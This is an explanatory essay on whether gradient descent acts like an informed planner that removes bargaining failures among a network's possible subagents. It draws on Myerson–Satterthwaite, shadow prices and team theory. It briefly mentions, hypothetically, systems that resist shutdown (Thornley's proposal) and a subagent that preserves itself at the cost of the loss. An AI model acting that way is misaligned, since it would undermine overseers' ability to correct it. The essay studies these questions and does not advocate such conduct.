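# Does gradient descent remove bargaining problems inside a neural network?

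## Bargaining between subagents, and what an informed planner would change

A neural network is a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, and gradient descent is the usual method for adjusting them. Some theorists picture an intelligent system as a group of smaller agents with their own wants, who bargain over what the whole system does. Economists have long known that bargainers with private information, meaning facts the others cannot observe, sometimes miss deals that would leave all of them better off. If a neural network were a group of this kind, it might waste some of its ability for the same reason.

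Gradient descent gives reason to doubt that bargaining problems persist inside a neural network. It computes how every part of the network affects the result, then changes all the parts at once without needing any part's consent. Economists often compare a bargain with what an informed planner would achieve. This imagined decision-maker knows everything the parties know and can impose the best joint plan. If training resembles such a planner, bargaining problems inside a network should not arise, or should not last. Whether training does resemble one depends on what the parts of a network are like.

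Here, a component is any part of a network that someone can adjust or study separately, from a single number up to a large module, whether or not it has goals. A subagent is a component that has its own preferences and acts on them.

### Why describe one system as many agents

The usual argument for treating a capable system as a single agent relies on coherence theorems. Roughly, these theorems show that a system gives up something it values unless its choices maximize a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. For example, a shopper who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a little for each swap and keep returning to the same item with less money.

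John Wentworth's *Why Subagents?* (2019) considers a case that the theorems tend to leave out. Suppose someone prefers both pepperoni pizza and mushroom pizza to plain cheese, and prefers a pizza with both toppings to any of these, but between pepperoni and mushroom keeps whichever they already have. No series of offers can drain this person of money, because the preferences never form a cycle. Yet no utility function fits them. Giving pepperoni and mushroom equal utility would mean the person was indifferent, and an indifferent person would swap one for the other whenever the swap was free, which this person won't do. Theorists call such preferences incomplete.

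A committee of two can reproduce the pizza-eater's preferences exactly. One member likes pepperoni and is indifferent to mushrooms, the other likes mushrooms and is indifferent to pepperoni, and both must approve any change. They approve a move from cheese to either topping because neither loses by it. The pepperoni lover vetoes a move from pepperoni to mushroom, and the mushroom lover vetoes the move back. With one axis for each member, cheese is at (0, 0), pepperoni at (1, 0), mushroom at (0, 1) and the pizza with both at (1, 1), and the committee accepts a move only if neither coordinate falls. Wentworth claims that a committee like this one exists for any finite set of preferences without cycles. The smallest number of members needed is the order dimension of the preferences, which is two for the pizza-eater.

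Wentworth's main real example is a financial market. Traders swap goods whenever a swap hurts none of them, and outsiders find it very hard to extract free money from the result. But the market generally has no utility function, because what it will hold at given prices depends on how wealth is distributed among the traders, which depends on history. Traders do not spontaneously redistribute their wealth, so the existing distribution stays in place. Wentworth extended the idea to people, guessing that a complete scan of a human brain would be more likely to reveal several optimizers negotiating with one another than a single one, though he expected neither description to be complete.

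The committee theorem is about choices. A committee of two can reproduce the pizza-eater's choices even if nothing inside the eater corresponds to either member. Showing that a system such as a neural network really contains subagents therefore requires evidence about its insides as well as its behaviour.

### The contract argument

By 2023 Wentworth had changed his mind about part of this. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had persuaded him that a committee with vetoes passes up gains which its members could collect by signing contracts with one another. Wentworth and David Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, set out the argument with themselves as the committee. They have to share a pizza, and their utilities are these:

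| | Cheese | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Sausage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| John | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

In this artificial setup, someone offers three times to replace John and David's pizza with a randomly chosen one, and they accept only if both prefer the new one. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but they can't get from mushroom to pepperoni through anchovy, because John would veto the switch to anchovy and David would veto the switch from anchovy to pepperoni.

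Before any offers arrive, John and David make a deal. John stops blocking the change from mushroom to anchovy, and in return David stops blocking the change from anchovy to pepperoni. The committee now ranks all five toppings, from best to worst, as sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom and cheese, so a utility function can describe its choices.

The deal may be bad for David if his concession comes into play more often than John's, because he then loses anchovy on balance. Wentworth and Lorell solve this by having a weighted coin decide, at signing, whether each man's waiver takes effect. They choose the weights so that the expected amount of anchovy doesn't change. The only expected change is then a shift from mushroom to pepperoni, which both men like.

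They leave the odds open, but the example is small enough to work out. Suppose that the pair start with cheese and that each offer is equally likely to be any of the five toppings. The chances of ending with each topping, out of 125, are then:

| | Cheese | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | Sausage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No contract | 1 | 13 | 21 | 29 | 61 |
| Both waivers certain | 1 | 7 | 19 | 37 | 61 |
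| John's waiver certain, David's with probability 7/9 | 1 | 7 | 21 | 35 | 61 |

In the bottom row, anchovy is back at 21, and six chances in 125 have moved from mushroom to pepperoni. Each man gains 6/125 of a unit of utility on average.

Wentworth and Lorell argue that the trick works whenever a system prefers some option B to some option A and has no preference between either of them and a third option C. They show that where no such trio exists, a utility function already fits the system's preferences. A committee whose members can write contracts has a reason to keep writing them until it behaves as one utility maximizer. They present this as an intuitive argument that still needs a rigorous version, and they list its weaknesses. For instance, two members might hold different beliefs about which offers are coming, and then there may be no pair of coin weights that appeals to both.

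The weakest step in the argument is the choice of contract. Wentworth and Lorell concede that once the members may write any contract they like, "all we have left is a bargaining problem", and a committee could stay stuck if the bargaining broke down. In the comments under *Why Not Subagents?*, one of them added that he wished this step were more constructive.

In the pizza example, John and David can bargain over q, the probability that David's waiver takes effect, while John's waiver stays certain. Compared with no contract, John gains (18q − 8)/125 and David gains (13 − 9q)/125. Both gain for any q between 4/9 and 1, but John wants q as high as possible and David wants it low. Setting q to 7/9 splits the gain equally, but neither is obliged to care about that. If each knows the other's utilities, they can see the whole range of q that benefits both. If each knew only his own tastes, David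 could exaggerate his love of anchovy to hold q down, John could exaggerate his dislike of it to push q up, and they might fail to agree on a contract that both wanted.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley raised a different objection in a reply under the post. He had a stake in the question, because he had proposed incomplete preferences as a way to build capable systems that do not resist shutdown. He argued that a system can avoid waste without completing its preferences if it never chooses a sequence of trades when another available sequence is at least as good by every member's utility function and better by at least one. A committee that followed this rule and saw the whole route from mushroom through anchovy to pepperoni would take it. Wentworth answered that real agents seldom know in advance which trades they will be offered. Thornley extended the rule to chances by having the system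 compare the lotteries open to it. He added that a short-sighted system that misses a gain will not know it missed one, and so has no reason to change. He did grant that a far-sighted designer might complete a short-sighted system's preferences from outside. Wentworth and Lorell had mentioned gradient descent as a candidate for that role.

Thornley's rule weakens the claim that committees must turn into single maximizers, but it does less to remove the bargaining problem, because it is a rule for a single chooser. Two people with vetoes would still have to agree to follow it and agree on which of the permitted sequences to take.

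Other readers questioned the bargaining itself. One asked whether members who dislike the cost of making deals might prefer to remain a committee. Another imagined the two men on a desert island with a rescue boat that has room for one, and thought one would be more likely to kill the other than to settle the matter by contract. The objection with the most theory behind it was that even free contracts might go unsigned, for the usual reasons that rational agents fail to trade efficiently. The commenter who raised it cited the Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem.

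### What private information costs

Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite's 1983 theorem concerns a seller who owns an object and a buyer who might want it. Each knows what the object is worth to them, but knows only the range and likelihood of the other's value. If the two ranges overlap, no bargaining procedure can guarantee that the object changes hands exactly when the buyer values it more, as long as both must find it worthwhile to be honest and to take part, and nobody puts in money from outside. Loertscher and Marx (2024), in *Bargaining among partners*, note that the result holds for any probabilities that are positive throughout the overlapping ranges. They also cite studies of retail and media markets where negotiations break down.

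In the standard example, the seller's cost c and the buyer's value v are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. An informed planner has them trade whenever v exceeds c. The gap d = v − c has density 1 − d for d between 0 and 1, so the expected gain from trade is the integral of d(1 − d) from 0 to 1, which is 1/6. Economists call this outcome the first best, meaning the best available to someone who knows every party's information.

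Unlike the planner, a mediator has to ask the buyer for their value v and the seller for their cost c. One way to get honest answers is to let the trade happen whenever the reported value exceeds the reported cost, with the buyer paying the reported cost and the seller receiving the reported value. Neither party gains by lying, because their own report affects only whether the trade happens, not the price they face. But the mediator loses v − c on every trade. The expected loss is 1/6, equal to the entire expected gain from trade.

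No procedure can make every worthwhile trade without a subsidy. An honest buyer has to keep part of her gain, or she would do better by claiming a lower value. If values and costs are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the most that any procedure can collect from a buyer of value v averages 2v − 1, and the least that it must pay a seller of cost c averages 2c. Loertscher and Marx give the general formulas, v − (1 − F(v))/f(v) for the buyer and c + F(c)/f(c) for the seller, where F is the cumulative distribution and f the density of the buyer's value or the seller's cost. In the uniform case, a trade with gap d = v − c therefore adds d to the joint gain and, on average, 2d − 1 to the mediator's balance. The mediator loses money on trades with a gap below one half, and loses the most on those with the smallest gaps, which add the least to the joint gain.

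The best procedure that needs no subsidy therefore skips trades with small gaps. If it allows only trades with a gap of at least t, the mediator's expected balance is the integral of (2d − 1)(1 − d) from t to 1, or −(1 − t)²(1 − 4t)/6. The balance is −1/6 under the planner's rule (t = 0) and reaches zero at t = 1/4. Buyer and seller then trade only when v exceeds c by at least a quarter, and the expected gain falls from 1/6 to 9/64.

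Economists call 9/64 the second best, meaning the best outcome available under incentive constraints, which require that a party gain by telling the truth or doing its part. It preserves 27/32 of the planner's gain, about 84 per cent. Trade falls proportionally more, from half of all meetings to 9/32, because the procedure gives up many trades that were each worth little.

People can reach this outcome without a mediator. Suppose the seller writes down an asking price and the buyer writes down a bid, and they trade at the midpoint if the bid is at least as high as the ask. In the equilibrium with linear strategies, a seller with cost c asks for 2c/3 + 1/4 and a buyer with value v bids 2v/3 + 1/12, so they trade exactly when v − c is at least 1/4. A seller with a cost of 0.40 asks for about 0.52 and a buyer with a value of 0.60 bids about 0.48, so they don't trade, although any price between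 0.40 and 0.60 would have benefited both. Each shaded their number by the amount that gives them the best average payoff when the other does the same, so neither made a mistake.

Unequal bargaining power lowers the joint gain further. Loertscher and Marx calculate that a seller who can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer will set a price of (1 + c)/2, and the expected joint gain then falls to 1/8.

### Five conditions

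The theorem needs several conditions to hold together. For the seller and buyer, removing any one of the five below makes the planner's 1/6 achievable.

1. Separate interests. The buyer's payoff is v minus the price and the seller's is the price minus c, so each would like to move the price at the other's expense. If both cared only about the total, v − c, neither would have a motive to shade a number. They would face what economists call a team problem, in which the parties share one goal but hold different information, and two people who could each say one number aloud would solve it at once.

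2. Private information. Each number is hidden from the other party, and the ranges overlap, so that neither can be sure that a trade is worth making. If the buyer's values ran from 1 to 2 and the seller's costs from 0 to 1, a fixed price of 1 would suit every possible pair, and the secrecy that remained would do no harm. Loertscher and Marx make the size of the gap between the ranges into a measure of how much private information matters. With a wide enough gap, bargaining is efficient whatever the balance of power.

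3. Strategic reports. Each party chooses what to reveal and will misreport when that pays. In the notation of Loertscher and Marx, a party of type θ (the buyer's value, say) who expects to receive the object with probability q and to pay m must do at least as well by the truth as by any false report θ′, so that θq(θ) − m(θ) ≥ θq(θ′) − m(θ′). Software might be able to escape this requirement in a way that people cannot. DiGiovanni and Clifton, in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, study computer agents that can commit themselves to reveal private information on condition that the other side does its part. The commenter who cited the theorem against Wentworth and Lorell had thought of contracts like these, and expected them to be expensive to make.

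4. The right to refuse. Each party can walk away after learning its own number. Suppose instead that buyer and seller sign before they learn anything, and agree to trade whenever v exceeds c, with the buyer paying the seller (v² − c²)/2 + 1/4 whether or not they trade. Honest reports are then each side's best policy, the payments balance, and each side expects to gain 1/12, for a total of 1/6. The trouble comes later. A buyer who finds that her value is 0 now expects to lose 1/12, as does a seller who finds that his cost is 1, and either would tear the agreement up if the law allowed it.

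5. A balanced budget. No outsider adds money. A patron willing to put in 1/6 per meeting on average could run the mediator's honest scheme for ever, and the parties would trade exactly when they should.

The effect of the right to refuse also depends on what each party keeps if it refuses. Loertscher and Marx show that when both sides already own a share of the object and have equal bargaining power, efficient agreement is typically possible for a wide range of shares. The impossibility result applies to the extreme case in which one side owns everything at the start.

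John and David sign the pizza contract before any offers arrive, which resembles the early agreement in the fourth condition, but they already know their own tastes. If those tastes were secret, signing before the offers came would not protect them, because they would already have the private information that matters. Only a contract signed before they had tastes would protect them, and people cannot sign one. A process that shapes the members' preferences is in a different position, because it acts before those preferences form.

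### How gradient descent changes a network

A neural network's weights are its adjustable numbers. Engineers train the network by running it on examples, computing a single number called the loss that measures how badly it did, and adjusting the weights to reduce it. A language model learns to predict text, so its loss is high when it gave a low probability to the word that came next.

The gradient lists, for each weight, the rate at which the loss would change if that weight alone moved slightly. Gradient descent moves all the weights a small step in the direction opposite the gradient, which is the direction in which the loss falls fastest, then computes a new gradient and repeats, often many thousands of times. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the version in common use, estimates the gradient from a small batch of examples at each step.

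A network with two weights can show how gradient descent works. Suppose it multiplies its input first by w₁ and then by w₂, and the loss is the square of the error. With w₁ = 2, w₂ = 1, an input of 1 and a correct answer of 3, the output is 2 and the loss is 1. The gradient is −2 for w₁ and −4 for w₂, so raising either weight slightly would lower the loss, and raising w₂ would lower it twice as fast. Subtracting 0.05 times the gradient changes w₁ to 2.1 and w₂ to 1.2, which raises the output to 2.52 and lowers the loss to about 0.23.

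Dividing a change among the weights is a form of credit assignment, which means determining how responsible each component is for a result and therefore how it changes. In a deep network, thousands or millions of weights lie between an early component and the final answer. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm, applies the chain rule backwards from the loss to compute the whole gradient in one pass.

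In ordinary training, all the components receive shared credit, so the same loss determines how each of them changes. Engineers can also build systems with separate credit, in which some components change in response to a signal other than the whole system's loss, such as a reward for one module's own performance. A module with its own reward has at least the beginnings of a separate interest to bargain for. The distinction between shared and separate credit also appears in later proposals such as coalitional agency, which treat a mind as a coalition of parts.

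Nothing in the two-weight calculation corresponds to an offer, a bluff or a refusal. That does not settle whether large networks have bargaining problems, because training could in principle produce components that respond to one another in more complicated ways than two multiplications do. A finished network also keeps running after training stops, when no gradient corrects it. Both periods therefore matter, while the weights are changing and while people are using the network. In each period, the Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem applies only as far as its five conditions hold inside the network.

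## The case that gradient descent is an informed planner

An informed planner must know what each party can contribute and have the power to carry out a plan. The argument that training meets both conditions rests on backpropagation, which calculates how much each intermediate quantity in a network affects the final result.

### A price inside a two-weight network

The two-weight network from earlier multiplies the input x by w₁ to get a middle value h, then multiplies h by w₂ to get the output y. The loss is ½(y − t)², where t is the correct answer. If x = 1, t = 2 and both weights are 1, then h and y are both 1 and the loss is 0.5.

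Backpropagation starts at the output, where the derivative of the loss with respect to y is y − t, or −1, so a slightly larger y would lower the loss. Multiplying by w₂ gives the derivative with respect to h, which is also −1. The gradient for w₁ is the derivative at h times x, and the gradient for w₂ is the derivative at y times h. Both are −1. A step of 0.1 therefore raises each weight to 1.1 and the output to 1.21, and the loss falls to about 0.312.

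The derivative at h acts as a price. With its sign reversed, it is the amount of loss that one more unit of h would save. The update to w₁ depends on this price and on x, and on nothing else in the network. If h fed a thousand further layers instead of one multiplication, the update would still need only one price for h, because the price would already include the effect of all those layers. The optimizer sets the price from w₂ and the remaining error, and then sets a new one after each step:

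| Steps taken | w₁ and w₂ | Output y | Price of y | Price of h | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 1.100 | 1.210 | 0.790 | 0.869 | 0.312 |
| 2 | 1.187 | 1.409 | 0.591 | 0.702 | 0.175 |
| 3 | 1.257 | 1.580 | 0.420 | 0.528 | 0.088 |

The prices fall as the output approaches 2, because less error remains. They reach zero when both weights are √2, about 1.414.

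Gradients like these are reliable only for small changes. At the start they predict that a step of 0.1 will reduce the loss by 0.2, and the actual reduction is about 0.188. A step of 1 would take both weights to 2 and the output to 4, and the loss would rise to 2. Gradient descent therefore uses the exact slope at the current weights but doesn't compare all possible weights, so it can settle at a point that is only locally best.

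Backpropagation computes the gradients for all the layers together, and the computation required grows only linearly with the number of layers and parameters, as *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) explains. Without it, an engineer could estimate the gradients by nudging one weight at a time and rerunning the network, but a million weights would require a million extra runs.

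### Lagrange multipliers and planning boards

Economists would call the price of h a shadow price, meaning the gain from relaxing a constraint by one unit. *Applications of a constrained mechanics methodology in economics* (2011) gives the example of a firm with limited machine hours. The shadow price of machine time is the extra profit from one more hour, which is the most the manager would pay for it. The usual way to find shadow prices is to attach a number, called a Lagrange multiplier, to each constraint.

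Yann LeCun (1988), in *A Theoretical Framework for Back-Propagation*, applied this method to neural networks by treating a network's own equations as the constraints. For the two-weight chain, the task is to minimize ½(y − t)² subject to h = w₁x and y = w₂h. With multipliers λ and μ, the combined expression, called the Lagrangian, is

½(y − t)² + λ(w₁x − h) + μ(w₂h − y)

Setting the Lagrangian's derivatives with respect to λ and μ to zero gives the two constraints, and solving them in order is the forward pass from input to output. Setting the derivatives with respect to y and h to zero gives μ = y − t = −1 and λ = w₂μ = −1, which is the backward pass. The derivatives with respect to the weights are λx and μh, the same gradients as before. The multipliers also behave as shadow prices should. Adding 0.1 to h from outside would lower the loss from 0.5 to 0.405, a saving of 0.095, which is close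 to the 0.1 predicted from λ.

LeCun took the method from optimal control, the theory of how to steer a system over time, and replaced time with the layer number. Recht (2016), in *Mates of Costate*, cites an account that traces the method to a 1961 paper by Bryson on "multi-stage allocation processes", so it began with a problem of allocating resources. Recht also notes that writing the constraints differently changes the multipliers but leaves the gradient the same. In the chain, an engineer could leave out h and write the single constraint y = w₂w₁x. h would then have no multiplier, yet both weights would change by the same amounts as before. The multiplier for h is therefore a convenience in the calculation, and no bargaining between w₁ and w₂ is needed to set it.

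Economists had designed similar planning procedures. *A Gradient Method for Approximating Saddle Points and Constrained Maxima* (Arrow and Hurwicz, 1951) described an economy with a central board, a price-fixing authority for each commodity and a manager for each plant. The board announces how much a small increase in each activity would add to social utility. Each manager expands the plant's activity at a rate equal to that value minus the cost of the extra inputs at current prices, and the authorities adjust prices according to excess demand. Managers need to know only their own technology. The board can simplify its own job by announcing only the marginal values of the final products. Each manager then multiplies those values by the plant's effect on final output. This is the chain rule, which backpropagation applies at every weight.

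Backpropagation and the 1951 scheme find prices differently. In the 1951 scheme, prices move towards their correct values while supply and demand are still out of balance. Arrow and Hurwicz proved convergence only from starting points close enough to the solution, and they noted that a naive version oscillates when all the relationships are linear. *The Lagrangian Brain* (He and Wu, 2026) models brain circuits with a descendant of the scheme, in which the multipliers also take time to adjust and can overshoot. Backpropagation does not have this problem, because the forward pass satisfies every constraint exactly and the backward pass solves for the prices that fit the current weights. Arrow's *Quantity Adjustments in Resource Allocation* describes a later method that is closer to backpropagation. It keeps the plan feasible throughout while moving the decisions along the gradient of the Lagrangian.

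The same mathematics describes both a planning board and a market. In *Competitive Markets as Distributed Backprop*, Wentworth follows a supply chain in which one company turns natural gas into ethylene, a second turns the ethylene into plastic, and a third moulds the plastic into food containers. If each company maximizes its profit and takes prices as given, the price of each intermediate good, measured in containers, is the derivative that backpropagation would compute. An essay on the forum LessWrong, *price recursion is the rational theory of reward*, states a theorem that in any such chain, if each firm adjusts its internal parameters in the direction that raises its profit at posted prices, the adjustments are identical to those of SGD.

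The match between a network and a market requires firms that cannot influence the prices they face, so it does not show that a network is a market of self-interested firms. Wentworth assumes that no company is large enough to move a price, and claims an exact match only for markets in equilibrium. In a chain, each firm has one supplier and one customer, so real firms would haggle over the price, and private information could make them miss good deals. Backpropagation avoids this haggling by calculating the price.

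### Reports, refusals and payments

Three of the five conditions behind the Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem appear to have no counterpart in ordinary training.

Planning boards also face strategic reporting, because a manager may gain by misdescribing his plant. Hurwicz showed in 1972 that such problems can arise under any procedure that leaves information spread among the participants. Economists then designed procedures that reward honesty, with partial success. *An incentive compatible planning procedure* (1978) proves convergence for economies with one public good (a good that everyone shares) and reports mixed results for more general cases.

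In the two-weight chain, if w₂ belonged to a manager who told the optimizer that h was worth half its true value, w₁ would rise only to 1.05, and the loss after one step would be about 0.357 instead of 0.312. The software that trains a network needs no such report, because it reads w₂ from memory and multiplies by it to calculate how much h is worth.

Components also have no way to block an update. The optimizer changes each weight even if the change reduces a component's influence or eliminates it.

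Training also doesn't need a balanced budget. If components had to pay for their inputs, the component containing w₂ in the chain would at first earn 1 for its output and owe 1 for h, so it would break even. Now suppose it computes y = w₂h² instead, with the same starting numbers. The price of y is still 1, but the price of h doubles to 2 because squaring makes the output twice as sensitive to h. The component would now earn 1 and owe 2, and a firm in that position would close unless someone covered its losses. Gradient descent still changes w₂ in the right direction, because the price is only a factor in a multiplication and nobody has to pay it.

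The argument that gradient descent is an informed planner assumes that training on one loss does not give components separate interests, and that no component has information hidden from the gradient. The training procedure alone does not guarantee either assumption, so both need evidence.

Even if subagents with their own preferences did form, training might still set the terms between them. Wentworth and Lorell raise this possibility in *Why Not Subagents?* while discussing a weakness in their own setup, where committee members ignore the future when they trade pizzas but plan for it when they sign a contract. They suggest this combination makes sense if a designer optimizes the members' preferences beforehand, and that "maybe evolution/SGD" could act as the designer. John and David would then not need to bargain over q, the probability that David gives up his veto, because the process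 that shaped them would already have set it. Wentworth and Lorell make the suggestion in passing and don't model how SGD would do this, so it shows only that the idea is coherent.

### Efficient for whom?

An economist's planner serves the parties. In the buyer and seller example, it maximizes v − c, the sum of their gains. Arrow and Hurwicz's board maximizes social utility. Albert and Hahnel, in *A Quiet Revolution in Welfare Economics*, note that procedures of this kind can find an efficient plan "assuming the Central Planning Board knows the social welfare function". Gradient descent lowers a loss that engineers chose, and the calculation leaves out any welfare the components might have. The LessWrong essay acknowledges a related gap in its market model, where price recursion describes how value passes back along the chain, but the utility function at the end has to come from elsewhere.

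The two-weight chain shows how this can matter. Suppose, for illustration, that the component containing w₁ preferred h to stay at 1. Training raises both weights together until each is about 1.414, so h also ends at about 1.414. Weights of w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 2 would also have brought the loss to zero while keeping h at 1. An economist who counted the component as a party would call the trained network inefficient, because the other weights would have satisfied the component's preference without increasing the loss.

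A planner with outside aims can also make a party worse off than it would be with no deal. Suppose a pizzeria could set John and David's vetoes and wanted to sell more anchovy. It would remove John's veto on switching from mushroom to anchovy and keep David's veto on switching from anchovy to pepperoni. The chance of ending with anchovy would rise from 21 in 125 to 28 in 125, but John's expected utility would fall by 8/125, so he would not have signed that contract. A pizzeria that wanted to sell mushroom would keep John's veto, because removing it cuts the chance of mushroom from 13 in 125 to 7 in 125. John and David would then miss gains that a contract could have given them both.

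The objection does not defeat the planner argument if the question is whether bargaining failures make a network worse at the task it was trained on, because the loss is then the right standard. But a low loss does not show that subagents inside the network, if there are any, have no deals left to make. That depends on whether the network's components have preferences, and what those preferences are.

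### Planning before the inputs arrive

The planner in the bargaining example knows the buyer's value and the seller's cost on the day they meet. Gradient descent runs earlier, during training, when the software has access to every weight and to every intermediate value on every training example. Once people start using the network, each component applies the same calculation to whatever input it receives.

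This difference can cause errors. Suppose the correct answer is always the input plus one, and the only training example is x = 1 with t = 2. The two-weight chain learns weights whose product is 2, which fits the example perfectly, but when a user enters 2, the network returns 4 instead of 3. Training on both cases brings the product to 1.6, so the chain returns 1.6 and 3.2, both slightly wrong. A planner who could reset the weights after seeing each input would choose a product of 2 for the first case and 1.5 for the second, and would make no errors.

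Planning early is not always worse than waiting, though. Suppose an engineer adds a third adjustable number to the network, a constant added to the output. If the product of the other two numbers is 1 and the constant is 1, the network gives the right answer for every input, so a planner would gain nothing by waiting. Training produces a policy, a rule for what to do in each situation, and a policy can be as good as a decision made on the spot if it takes account of the facts that matter. Wentworth and Lorell make a similar point about contracts. They suggest that when new information changes what the options are worth, a committee should commit to a policy instead of a fixed set of preferences.

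Acting early can even be an advantage, as it was for the buyer and seller who signed before they knew what the item was worth to each of them. The weights of a trained network are similar to their agreement, except that a component cannot back out later unless training has produced subagents that can act against the arrangement.

A component can still use only the information that reaches it. Suppose one part of a network receives v and another receives c, and training rewards the network for trading exactly when v is larger than c. Training doesn't push either part to distort what it passes on, because it updates both to reduce the same loss. But the network can follow the rule only if enough information about v and c reaches the same place before the network produces its output. If the connections between the parts carry too little, even the best policy that training can find will miss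 some good trades or make some bad ones.

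## The case that trained components are a team with limited communication

Training every component on the same loss may remove any reason for them to bargain but still leave them badly informed. Economists have a theory of such groups, which they call teams.

### Shared goals and separate information

The economist Jacob Marschak started the theory of teams in the 1950s. His *Elements for a Theory of Teams* (1955) proposed beginning the scientific study of organizations with one particularly simple form. He and Roy Radner later wrote the standard book on the subject, which defines a team as "an organization the members of which have only common interests". *Economic Analysis of Teams* (2006) quotes this definition beside a looser one from Bengt Holmström, which covers any group whose productive inputs are related. Holmström's definition includes workers who would each rather let the others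 do the work, whom Marschak and Radner's excludes.

Radner (2018), in an entry for *The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics*, adds that team members have the same beliefs, control different decisions and may act on different information. He places team theory between the study of a single person's decisions and game theory. It concerns who should know and control what, and which rule each member should then follow.

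Team members with no separate interests don't need most bargaining mechanisms. Groves, in *Incentives in Teams* (1973), points out that in standard team problems "there is no incentive problem since there is no conflict of interest". A member with the right to refuse a plan also has no reason to do so if the plan raises the shared payoff.

A team's best joint plan is always a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no member can gain by changing their choices alone. If one member could raise the shared payoff that way, the plan would not have been the best. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2022) credit this observation to Marschak and Radner in *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria*.

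A shared goal removes conflict between team members, but finding the best plan can still be difficult. *Sufficient Statistics for Team Decision Problems* recounts two results. Radner showed that the best rules are linear when all the uncertain quantities follow normal distributions and the cost is quadratic. Tsitsiklis and Athans proved that the general problem is NP-hard, so nobody knows a method that solves every large case in a reasonable time.

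A network's components fit Marschak and Radner's definition of a team only if they have no interests apart from reducing the loss. Components with no goals at all can fit it, because a theorist can assign them the loss as their common payoff. A subagent that preserved itself even when doing so increased the loss would not fit.

### One bit against the best bargain

The buyer and seller are a good test of how much a team loses when communication is limited. Suppose component A receives the buyer's value v and component B receives the seller's cost c, each uniform between 0 and 1. Training rewards both components with v − c if the trade happens and 0 otherwise. A can send B one of k messages, and B then decides whether to trade.

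The best use of the messages is to divide the range from 0 to 1 into k equal intervals and have A report which one contains v. B knows only that v averages m, the midpoint of that interval, so B should trade when c is below m. The expected gain is the integral of m − c over c from 0 to m, or m²/2.

Averaging over all the messages gives half the average of m². The average of v² is 1/3, and the average of m² falls short of it by the variance of v within an interval, which is 1/(12k²). The expected gain is therefore

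½(1/3 − 1/(12k²)) = 1/6 − 1/(24k²)

Unequal intervals would do worse. An interval of width w adds w³/24 to the team's loss, and when the widths must total 1, the sum of their cubes is smallest when they are equal.

| Messages | Bits | Expected gain | Share of the planner's 1/6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1/8 | 75% |
| 2 | 1 | 5/32 | 93.75% |
| 4 | 2 | 21/128 | 98.4% |
| 8 | 3 | 85/512 | 99.6% |

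The best bargain between a self-interested buyer and seller gains 9/64, even though they can name any numbers. A team that can exchange only "high" or "low" gains 10/64. In this example, conflicting interests reduce the gain more than losing nearly all the detail in v does.

The two pairs also make different mistakes. Under the best procedure that needs no subsidy, the self-interested pair never makes a bad trade, but it misses a good one in 7 meetings out of 32. The one-bit team makes the wrong decision in 4 meetings out of 32, and half of those are trades made at a loss. With a value of 0.60 and a cost of 0.40, A reports "high", B estimates v at 0.75, and they trade. The self-interested pair would miss this trade. With a value of 0.55 and a cost of 0.70, A again reports "high", so B trades and the team loses 0.15.

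The team's advantage over the bargainers depends on how much its members can communicate. A team that can send no message gains 1/8, or 8/64, which is less than the bargainers gain. Doubling the number of possible messages cuts the team's shortfall from the planner's gain to a quarter. If the connection between A and B carried a number with eight bits of precision, k would be 256, and the team would lose about four millionths of the planner's gain. Other distributions of v and c would change these figures.

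A wide network can still have a communication problem when many facts must share the same connection. If those eight bits had to serve eight unrelated trades, and A gave one bit to each, the team would lose 6.25 per cent of the gain on every trade.

### Separate learners with one reward

The calculation assumes that A and B already follow the best rules. In practice they would have to learn these rules, and separate learners might do so differently from a central program that adjusts both.

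Peshkin, Kim and colleagues proved in *Learning to Cooperate via Policy Search* that, for one common learning method, updating all the agents' parameters jointly is equivalent to having each agent update its own. They studied games in which several agents each receive their own observations, choose their own actions and all get the same reward. Each agent's policy has adjustable parameters that determine the probability of each action, given what the agent has observed.

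The learning method works by trial and error. After each play, it changes every parameter in proportion to the reward multiplied by the derivative of the logarithm of the probability of the actions taken. Actions that came before a high reward become more likely. A central learner would apply this rule to the joint policy, using the probability of everyone's actions together. For two agents whose policies are separate, that probability is a product:

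Pr(a₁, a₂) = Pr(a₁ | o₁, w₁) × Pr(a₂ | o₂, w₂)

Here a stands for an action, o for an observation and w for an agent's parameters. The logarithm turns the product into a sum in which only the first term contains w₁, so agent 1 can compute the derivative with respect to w₁ from its own observation and action. Since both agents receive the same reward, agent 1 makes exactly the change to w₁ that the central learner would have made. The same holds for agent 2, and Peshkin and colleagues prove it for any number of agents and for games that last many steps (Theorem 1).

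Suppose the reward is 10 if both agents play a and 0 otherwise. Agent 1 plays a with probability 0.6 and agent 2 with probability 0.5, and this time both do. The central learner differentiates ln(0.6 × 0.5) with respect to the first probability and gets 1/0.6. Agent 1, knowing nothing about agent 2, differentiates ln 0.6 and also gets 1/0.6. With a learning rate of 0.003, both methods raise the first probability by 0.003 × 10/0.6, from 0.60 to 0.65, and the second from 0.50 to 0.56.

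No one could tell from the updates alone whether one program made them all or each agent made its own. So the way a network's weights change can't settle whether its components are a planner's instruments or members of a team. The updates match only if the agents learn at the same time, as Peshkin and colleagues note, and the proof also requires them to share one reward. If agent 1 received a different reward, its updates would differ from the central learner's.

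The theorem compares two ways of training policies already split into parts. A planner who could choose any joint policy might do better than either. Peshkin and colleagues illustrate this with a meal in which one component picks the drink and another picks the food. They suppose the best diet is vodka with pickles 10 per cent of the time and milk with cereal the other 90 per cent. Components that choose independently at those rates will serve vodka with cereal 9 per cent of the time and milk with pickles another 9 per cent. The components would need a shared signal, such as the result of one random draw, to produce the best diet.

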